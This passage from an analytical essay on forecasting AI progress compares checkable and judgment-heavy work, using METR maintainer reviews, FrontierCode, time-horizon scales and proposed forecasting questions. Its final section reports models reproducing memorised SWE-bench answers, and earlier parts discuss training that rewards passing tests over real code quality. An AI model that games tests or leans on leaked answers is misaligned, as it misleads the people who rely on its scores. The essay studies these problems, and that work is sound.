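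The gap is large in every row, but the growth is highly uncertain. METR's confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty in the adjusted scores, because they leave out the margin of error on the 68%. That margin is about 13 points either way, since the figure comes from only 47 human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%.

METR acknowledges that its comparison with people is uneven. Human authors usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, while the models had one attempt. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

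### Later measurements

As of mid-November 2026, METR had not published a repeat of the maintainer study in *Notes*, the series where the original appeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newest suite, which covers abilities relevant to AI research.

The closest thing to a newer result is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote their own standards down as criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Programs check some of the criteria and a language model judges others. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would require it to meet before merging.

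One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails because the warning would split in two if somebody later changed where the function prints.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the top score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The same two models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these are weighted scores on the criteria, not acceptance rates, and Cognition separately reports the share of patches that pass. Checking whether METR's gap has narrowed would also require a tests-only score for the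 same patches and a sample of human patches judged the same way.

Evidence from real projects also shows that maintainers miss problems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent patches after projects merged them. The odds that a patch later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people in the same projects. If 10% of human patches needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agent patches would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster. Only 18 succeeded. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the patch worked.

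### Why a gap between graders is not yet evidence about training

METR's result is consistent with the verifiability explanation but may not directly confirm it. Tests and maintainers judge the same patches, with the same data behind them, and the models do worse by the maintainers' standard, which a program cannot apply.

Part of this gap comes from how METR calculated it. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers, so before the adjustment the maintainers' score could not be higher than the tests' score. Any extra requirement would have lowered it further, even one that is easy to check. For example, a large gap would have appeared if the maintainers had accepted only patches with an even number of lines.

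The more basic problem is that the verifiability explanation is about training, and METR changed the grader after training was over. The gap supports this explanation only if training rewarded the models for passing tests and not for the other things maintainers want. This may well be true, but the companies have not disclosed enough to confirm it.

Some of METR's results suggest explanations other than difficulty of checking. In the 2025 study, three of the four patches that passed every test had formatting faults. A program can find such faults in seconds, so difficulty of checking can't explain them. Perhaps nobody had rewarded the model for tidy formatting, or the agent needed clearer instructions. In the 2026 study, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed the tests, but GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality. Both models faced the same issues and the same maintainers,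 so the difference must come from the models or how their makers trained them. That fits the effort explanation at least as well as the checking explanation.

An experiment could test whether the training reward causes the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same computing power, rewarding one copy for passing tests and the other for passing tests and meeting the maintainers' standards. They would then run tests on new patches from both copies and have maintainers review them. If the copy trained only on tests improved a lot on the tests but little by the maintainers' standards, while the other improved on both, the reward would be a likely cause of the gap. If both copies improved equally by the maintainers' standards, practice on checkable work would be carrying over to work that is harder to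 check.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives a partial look at such a training run. Cognition started from Kimi K3, an open model, and trained it further with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for cost. The model's score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark with hidden automatic checks. Both gains are 5.8 points, which may mean that training on plain success and failure also improves the qualities maintainers want, or that some of the maintainers' standards were already part of what counted as success. The second explanation is possible because Cognition makes FrontierCode as well as the model, trained the model on following instructions, and repeatedly tightened its checks. Cognition also had no second copy trained with a different reward for comparison.

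### Measuring how checkable a task is

Forecasters could measure how often judges agree, how often they are wrong, and how much time and money each check takes. Usually they just assert that tests are easy to check against and maintainers' standards are not.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers independently judging each one. All five agreed on 62.4% of the patches. If the only possible verdicts were right and wrong, two randomly chosen reviewers of the same patch would agree 77% to 85% of the time, depending on whether the split votes were mostly 3 to 2 or 4 to 1.

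Raw agreement can mislead because two people who accept most patches will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two maintainers each accept 68% of patches. They would agree 56% of the time by chance (0.68² + 0.32²). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is about 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

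Agreement also depends on the rubric (a written list of criteria) that judges use, so a published kappa reflects both the work being judged and the rubric. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an agreement score of only 0.31 among three raters. When new raters shared a rubric, kappa between pairs of them was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged with two different rubrics, agreement between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49.

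A test suite gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests for their own particular change, so the tests can also reject a different solution that works. Experts can estimate both kinds of error by reviewing a random sample of passes and failures.

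The cost of a check is harder to estimate. Running tests costs almost nothing once someone has written them. Human review costs more, and AI code may need more of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. FrontierCode moves most of the human work to the start. At an assumed $100 an hour, 40 hours of a maintainer's time costs $4,000 per task. That is $400 per check over ten attempts, or 40 cents over 10,000, plus the cost of running the grader. A company that wants to train on maintainers' standards can therefore make each check much cheaper, as Karpathy's argument about creating rewards would suggest.

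Measuring all this for hundreds of tasks would take a long time. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses a quicker method, in which GPT-5.4 enters the environment of each METR task and answers yes or no on about 25 factors that might make the task difficult. These ratings are more consistent than one forecaster's impressions, but they are still a model's opinion, so they would be worth comparing with measured agreement and cost on a sample of tasks.

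### How much of a judgment people can write down

A maintainer might reject a patch for a reason that a program can detect, a reason that only fits in a sentence, or a reason that the maintainer can't explain. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, try to measure how much each of these contributes. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had judged them, including which pull requests GitHub projects merged, which papers conferences accepted and which short stories readers upvoted. They then built three kinds of model to predict these judgments:

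- a formula, which uses only measurements that a program can make
- a text, which adds written criteria that a language model applies
- a full model, trained on the raw texts and the judgments, with the criteria's scores as extra information.

The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, so Spangher and colleagues subtract that from each score before comparing them:

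share captured in writing = (AUC of the text − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, written criteria reach 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria capture 57% of what the full model can predict. Across the coding tasks, written criteria missed between 8% and 28%. For merged pull requests, a company could build a reward from either program checks or written criteria. The most useful program checks were whether the patch ran and whether it made failing tests pass without breaking others. The most useful written criteria were whether the message explained what had changed and why, and whether the patch had a single purpose.

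To test simpler explanations of the missing part, Spangher and colleagues used several methods to find more criteria, estimated the value of those they had not found, and improved the prompts and judges. None of this closed the gap. The gap's size depends on how thoroughly they removed accidental clues, such as a story's posting time. As they removed more of these, the full model's AUC for upvotes fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. Using 0.73 in the formula would raise the written share from 57% to 72%.

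The paper says it has not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. It counts a criterion as written down only if a language model can apply it, and a person might understand more from the same sentence. Two people who examined texts with large gaps could name qualities that many of the texts shared, such as clear writing, a surprise at the end or a new idea, but they often could not describe these qualities more precisely. Part of the apparent tacit knowledge may be due to words like "novel", which mean little to a judge that hasn't read the other texts.

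Even if the gap were entirely due to tacit knowledge, it would not support the tacit-knowledge explanation of uneven AI ability. The full model, a fairly small language model, learned from examples what the written criteria missed. A large gap therefore means that a judgment is hard to describe but that AI can learn at least some of it if people have left a record of their decisions. The explanation is more plausible for skills that leave no such record. It might also apply to whatever the full model fails to predict, but there the method can't separate tacit knowledge from personal taste and noise. A model that can predict which patches a project will merge may still be unable to write one.

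### Panels that can settle a question

A forecasting question about hard-to-check work can be resolved only if somebody checks the work. If a cheap and reliable check exists, the work is not so hard to check, and companies can train on it. If the check is unreliable, the answer will depend on luck. A panel of experts is a workable compromise because it is too slow and expensive to score millions of attempts in training but can be reliable enough to settle one question.

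The panel should not know who wrote each patch. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared patches within the same projects and found that, for nearly every type of change, maintainers merged patches from openly identified agents less often than human patches. This was not true of patches from undisclosed agents. Prejudice may explain the difference, but people may also supervise openly identified agents less. Hiding the author's name may not be enough, because AI code has a recognisable style and METR's maintainers might have remembered the old human patches. A study can use new, private issues so that reviewers have no old patches to remember and agents can't find the human solution online, as METR's agent did in several runs in 2025. It can also ask reviewers to guess the author after each verdict, and if they usually guess correctly, the blinding has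 failed.

Fixing a rubric in advance makes reviewers more consistent and stops the organisers from changing the standard after seeing the results. But a rubric captures only what people can write down about their judgments. Spangher and colleagues also found that putting more emphasis on written criteria made their models lose some of the unwritten preference. The rubric should therefore define merging, and reviewers should record their reasons for each rejection, but their overall verdict should determine the result. Using several reviewers reduces errors. If each independently misjudges 20% of patches, a majority of three is wrong on only about 10%. The benefit will be smaller in practice because real reviewers share some blind spots.

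Human patches are needed too, because a 60% acceptance rate for AI patches would be poor if people achieved 90% and excellent if they achieved 65%. They also help account for changes in maintainers' standards, which may become stricter or more lenient as AI writes more of the code. How people are recruited and paid can affect the comparison. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the human times behind a different METR benchmark. METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional network and paid by the hour, which gave people a reason to work slowly. When METR compared some of its recruits with the engineers who maintained the code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A fairer comparison would use people who already contribute to the project, pay them a fixed fee, and give them the same instructions and number of attempts as the AI.

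The question below counts only issues on which both the AI patch and the human patch pass the tests, which removes the gap built into METR's scoring. It needs about 300 such issues. With that many, if reviewers accept only the human patch on 25% of issues and only the AI patch on 15%, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 7 points. At three reviewers per patch and 20 minutes per review, the 600 patches would take 600 hours of reviewers' time.

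A forecaster might put the probability of a yes at 0.6 under the tacit-knowledge explanation and 0.5 under a narrow reading of verifiability, in which training rewards little besides passing tests. The probability might be 0.25 under the effort explanation, because good code is valuable and companies have a strong reason to work on it, and 0.2 under the common-curve view. A yes would then favour tacit knowledge over the common-curve view by a factor of 3, and a no would favour the common-curve view by a factor of 2. A yes would favour narrow verifiability over effort by a factor of only 2, and a no would favour effort by a factor of only 1.5.

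> By 31 December 2028, will an independent study show that maintainers accept patches from the best AI agent at least 10 percentage points less often than patches from human contributors, when both pass the same tests? To qualify, a study must use unpublished issues from at least ten open-source projects and test the model that each of at least three companies describes as its most capable public one. The best agent is the one that passes the hidden tests on the most issues. For each issue, every agent and one person submit one patch each, with the same instructions and no feedback from reviewers. The person works without AI for a fixed fee, and the project must already have merged at least three of that person's changes. The comparison includes only issues on which both the best agent and the person pass the hidden tests, and there must be at least 300 of them. Three maintainers or regular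 reviewers of the project judge each patch without knowing who wrote it. Each uses a rubric fixed before the study to decide whether they would merge the patch, and the majority verdict counts. After each verdict, they guess whether an AI wrote the patch. If more than 75% of the guesses are correct, the study does not qualify. If several studies qualify, the latest one published by 31 December 2028 is used. If none does, the question is resolved by the latest independent study published by then in which maintainers, without knowing the authors, judged at least 100 AI patches and 100 human patches that had passed the same kind of tests. In either case, the answer is yes if the human acceptance rate is at least 10 points higher than the best agent's, and no otherwise. If there is no study of either kind, the question is void.

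## Checkable and judgment-heavy research tasks: one rate of progress or two?

A gap like the one between test results and maintainers' judgments doesn't show whether AI improves more slowly at work that needs judgment, because AI could have started lower at that work and be improving just as fast. Anthropic and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, disagreed about this in June 2026. Anthropic wrote that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord replied that hard-to-check tasks follow a different curve, with a lower plateau.

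### Anthropic's case for one curve

The evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes mostly from the company's own staff working with its model Claude. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave the coding agent, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many staff also think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

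In another study, Anthropic tested research judgment using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour during an investigation. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

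Anthropic also argues that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles, and then they became good at both.

The 76% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a task can be "open-ended" at the start and still have a result that is easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Although nobody knew beforehand what the answer would look like, it was easy to see whether the crashes had stopped. The verifiability explanation predicts rapid progress on such tasks. A Claude model also decided which sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had needed to make corrections, so a session with an unnoticed fault could count as a success.

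The study of next steps bears more directly on the dispute, but Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The sample is also small. If the two results came from independent samples, the margin of error on the 13-point rise would be about 12 points, though it may be narrower because both models faced the same moments.

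Even at face value, the measure for open-ended tasks rose faster (50 points in six months) than the measure for next steps (13 points in five months). Anthropic acknowledges that more data and computing power might not produce the judgment of a great researcher, though it considers a stall unlikely.

### The case for a second curve

Ord's position fits how laboratories train models. Reinforcement learning works best when results can be checked quickly and reliably, so it should speed up progress on checkable work first. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three metrics, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

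If they have not, there are two rates of progress, at least for now. The claim that judgment-heavy tasks will plateau at a lower level is stronger, because it requires a reason for progress to stop. One possible reason is that a model learns judgment mainly by imitating people and so stops near their level. Another is that the most valuable judgment is tacit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This shows a chasm at the time of the test, but a single round can't show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which could show whether it is. Narayanan has written that the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgment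 might be overcome in the near future, so one can believe in the chasm without expecting a permanent plateau.

### METR's November results

By early 2026, METR's older tasks could no longer measure the best models well. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but few of them were long enough that a leading model would fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

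For the 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

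Models' results were less impressive on two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the AI-designed evaluations seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal describes the first finding slightly differently, writing that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use.

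These are most likely two measures of the same work, a yes-or-no verdict on whether METR would use a design and a grade for the design's quality. No design has received a yes, but the grades improved clearly within a year, so the results support a plateau if only the verdict is reported and a lag if only the grade is. A forecasting question about "useful" evaluations would therefore have to define "useful", preferably by what METR does with the design.

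A different weakness of the philosophical task is that a laboratory could train on it. The task probably uses LMCA, a collection of conceptual arguments with human ratings, which METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Rating an argument takes judgment, but a laboratory with enough human ratings could use them as an answer key. Training a model to design evaluations is harder because somebody has to assess every new design.

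METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. There are few judgment tasks, as Faisal notes, and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. So the November results are good evidence of a gap between checkable and judgment-heavy tasks, and of some progress on both, but they can't yet show whether the rates of progress differ.

### What OpenAI's staff ask agents to do

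*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before METR's update, gives figures on how OpenAI's researchers use agents. Agents did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

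The last two figures don't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgment. Tests can usually show whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Deciding whether a training run looks healthy seems to need more judgment, yet the agents did far better at it. The coding tasks may simply have been harder, but there is no way to tell without tasks of matched difficulty.

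*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with an estimate extrapolated from METR's data. The estimate is 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the internal figure for Google. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

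This is the best available evidence for two rates, because it covers real work at several dates. But employees choose the tasks, and their choices change as agents improve. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers hand over harder work every month, growth on that work will understate growth on any fixed set of tasks. Anthropic's internal success rates have the same problem, and Anthropic warns in its report that changes in workload can shift them in the short term.

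### How the scale can reverse the answer

Suppose that in one year AI's success rate rises from 50% to 75% on a set of judgment tasks and from 80% to 95% on a set of checkable tasks. The gain in percentage points is larger on the judgment tasks (25 versus 15), but the failure rate falls by half on those tasks and by three-quarters on the checkable ones.

Statisticians often use log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. For a success rate p,

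log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, the judgment tasks gain ln 3 − ln 1, or 1.10, and the checkable tasks gain ln 19 − ln 4, or 1.56, so the checkable tasks now come out ahead. Both calculations are correct. Percentage points show how many more tasks out of a hundred AI can do, and log-odds are better suited to comparing progress at different distances from a perfect score.

Human time is METR's scale. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve for each model that relates success to the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. In symbols,

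log-odds of success = β × ln(H / t)

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues found that leading models' 80% horizons are about 0.2 times their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that β, a gain of 1.10 in log-odds multiplies the time horizon by 3.6, and a gain of 1.56 multiplies it by 6.1.

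Those results depend on the assumption that task length affects success equally for both kinds of task. If success on judgment tasks fell only half as steeply with length, the same gain of 1.10 would multiply their horizon by 12.8, putting judgment tasks ahead again.

| Scale | Judgment tasks, 50% to 75% | Checkable tasks, 80% to 95% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 15 | judgment |
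| Log-odds | 1.10 | 1.56 | checkable |
| Time horizon, same β | × 3.6 | × 6.1 | checkable |
| Time horizon, half the β for judgment | × 12.8 | × 6.1 | judgment |

Human time can measure any task a person can finish, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended it to self-driving and computer use. But equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight line, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If judgment tasks also have a range where difficulty barely rises with human time,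 and AI is still in it, AI's horizon on those tasks could grow very fast without much improvement in the model.

Errors in the human times affect comparisons of levels more than estimates of growth. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times can shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount cancels out of a growth rate, but not out of a comparison between the levels of two sets of tasks, such as Naam's ratios of 33 and 41. Those ratios are large enough to survive an error of 2.3 times, but a gap of two or three times would not be.

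The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes, roughly, that

log-odds of a benchmark score = slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)

and finds the slopes, difficulties and capabilities that best fit all the scores together. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests, and a benchmark can be replaced when it becomes too easy. For the present dispute, though, the index assumes the thing in question, since each model has only one capability. A judgment benchmark on which scores rise slowly will tend to get a low slope, and the index will continue to show a single rate of progress.

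Forecasters could instead fit one index to judgment tasks and another to checkable ones. They would then need a convention for how many points on the first equal a point on the second. A reasonable one is to test people on both kinds of task and set the distance between a typical professional and a leading expert to 10 points on each index.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. If he is right, "the same rate" means nothing without a specified scale. Anthropic's post combines success rates, task lengths and code speed-ups, which rose from about 3 times to 52 times in a year. These all follow "the same curve" in the loose sense that they rise steeply. A forecasting question needs a stricter definition, and its author has to choose the scale before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, each side can pick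 the scale that supports its explanation.

### Lag, slow transfer and a lower plateau

Suppose we measure success rates in log-odds, and checkable tasks gain 0.8 a year. Judgment-heavy tasks now have a 20% success rate. They might be behind but improving at the same 0.8 a year. They might gain only 0.6 a year because practice on checkable tasks carries over only partly. Or they might approach a ceiling of 60%, with the share of that ceiling reached gaining 1.0 a year in log-odds, so that the success rate rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. The table gives the success rate in each case, using invented numbers.

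| Judgment tasks | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 20% | 36% | 55% | 86% |
| Slow transfer | 20% | 31% | 45% | 73% |
| Lower plateau | 20% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

At the end of 2028, the three results are within 10 points of one another. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on each is also about 10 points. The difference is clear by 2030, but that is too late for a question that resolves in 2028.

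Better-chosen measurements would help even more than additional tasks. Testers could plot each model's log-odds on judgment tasks against its log-odds on checkable tasks, so that the comparison doesn't depend on dates. A lag would produce a line with a slope of 1 below the diagonal, slow transfer would produce a slope below 1, and a plateau would produce a line that flattens as models improve. This requires testing perhaps a dozen models of very different strength on the same tasks, which is possible today with older models, though some would have to be left out. When METR changed its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them.

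Short, easy judgment tasks can give an early sign of a plateau. If AI is only lagging on judgment, it should soon match experts on nearly all of these tasks, even while it still fails at long ones. If it stops well below experts on ten-minute tasks, a general ceiling becomes much more plausible. Researchers could also vary the training, which would give the most direct evidence on transfer.

An apparent ceiling on AI performance can come from the tasks rather than the model. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Suppose 15% of them were. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85). On METR's curve, with a β of 0.86, that higher threshold would cut the 80% time horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. Unclear requests and unreliable judges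 have much the same effect as impossible tasks, and both are probably more common in judgment-heavy work. Experts therefore need to attempt the same tasks under the same judges, so that a limit on everyone's score is not mistaken for a limit on AI.

### Tasks that start at the same score

Starting both groups of tasks from the same success rate avoids much of the problem with scales, because the choice of scale then can't change which group improved more. Suppose a model from 2026 succeeds at 25% of each group, and the best model of 2028 succeeds at 80% of the checkable tasks and 60% of the judgment tasks. The checkable tasks have gained more in percentage points, in log-odds and on any other scale that increases with the success rate. The question still has to specify a scale, because the size of the difference depends on it.

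If AI is weaker at judgment today, matching the two groups at a 25% AI success rate will select judgment tasks that are easier for people than the checkable ones, or at least shorter. The question below therefore requires experts to do about equally well on both groups, but it doesn't require the tasks to take people the same amount of time. A plateau that affects only the longest and most difficult judgments could therefore go undetected.

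The organisers also have to guard against luck when they choose tasks. If they keep the judgment tasks on which the 2026 model happened to do well, its score will drop on later attempts. They can detect this by running the model again on the tasks they chose. The 2026 model should have open weights, so anyone can download and run it and no company can withdraw it before the test.

With 150 tasks in each group and final scores of about 80% and 65%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. A 15-point threshold is therefore unlikely to be crossed by luck alone. If checkable tasks rise from 25% to 80%, a yes means that judgment tasks gained no more than about 70% as much in log-odds. These are illustrative probabilities for that outcome:

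| Claim about judgment-heavy research | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
| It improves at the same rate after a late start (common-curve view) | 0.15 |
| It improves if laboratories pay for the training, and they want to automate research (effort explanation) | 0.30 |
| It improves more slowly because practice on checkable tasks carries over only partly (verifiability explanation) | 0.60 |
| It approaches a lower plateau (Ord) | 0.70 |

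A yes would favour Ord's plateau over the common-curve view by a factor of 4.7, and a no would favour the common-curve view by a factor of 2.8. Neither answer would help much to distinguish a plateau from slow transfer. Distinguishing them would require the plot of many models or the test on short tasks.

> By 31 December 2028, will an independent study show that the best AI model succeeds at least 15 percentage points less often on judgment-heavy research tasks than on checkable ones, when a 2026 model did about equally well on both? A qualifying study must use at least 150 unpublished AI research tasks of each kind. A program grades the checkable tasks. The judgment-heavy tasks ask for a research plan, an evaluation design or a choice between experiments, and three experts who do not know who wrote each answer decide by majority whether it is good enough to use without major changes. The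 2026 model must have open weights and have been released between 1 July and 31 December 2026. On fresh attempts after the organisers have fixed the tasks, it must score between 15% and 35% on each kind. Experienced researchers working without AI must score between 75% and 95% on each kind. In each case, the two scores may differ by at most 5 points. The study must also test the model that each of at least three companies describes as its most capable public one, with the same tools and spending limit for both kinds of task. The best model is the one with the highest average of the two scores, and it must score at least 60% on the checkable tasks. The answer is yes if it scores at least 15 points lower on the judgment-heavy tasks than on the checkable ones, and no otherwise. If several studies qualify, the latest one published by 31 December 2028 determines the answer. If none qualifies,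 the same 15-point threshold is applied to the latest independent study published by then that tests a 2026 model and a leading 2028 model on at least 50 research tasks of each kind, provided that the 2026 model's two scores differ by at most 10 points. If no such study exists either, the question is void.

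## Benchmark thresholds and leaked answers: SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

All the questions so far need new tasks, and most also need paid experts. It is much cheaper to ask whether the top score on an existing benchmark will pass some threshold by a given date. The main danger is contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so it can be misleading evidence about why AI is good at a kind of work. SWE-bench Verified, in programming, and FrontierMath, in mathematics, both had this problem, and both also contained many faulty items.

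### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each problem comes from an issue that one of 12 Python projects had already fixed. A model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. The patch passes if the tests for the fix succeed and no older test breaks. Some problems were unfair, for example because the tests rejected good patches, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how companies were soon quoting it in launch posts and sales decks. The scenario *AI 2027* included a forecast of its top score.

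In the six months before February 2026, the record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems were to blame. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 82 of them (59.4%, or 16% of the whole benchmark), they found faults that made the problem extremely hard or impossible to pass. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, so the record was already close to the highest score a model could reach without having seen the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch had estimated the error rate at only 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

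In one of the faulty problems, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A model that fixes the issue still fails unless it guesses the name or remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required an unstated parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who used Django might know this too, so the example doesn't prove that the model had seen the benchmark.

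OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the human fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix after a short hint. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. But as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its labels for each problem, so outsiders can't calculate a score on the clean ones.

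On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 SWE-Bench Pro problems. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One set of tests came from a version of the code in which the operator "is not one of" did the same thing as "is one of", so a correct patch would fail them.

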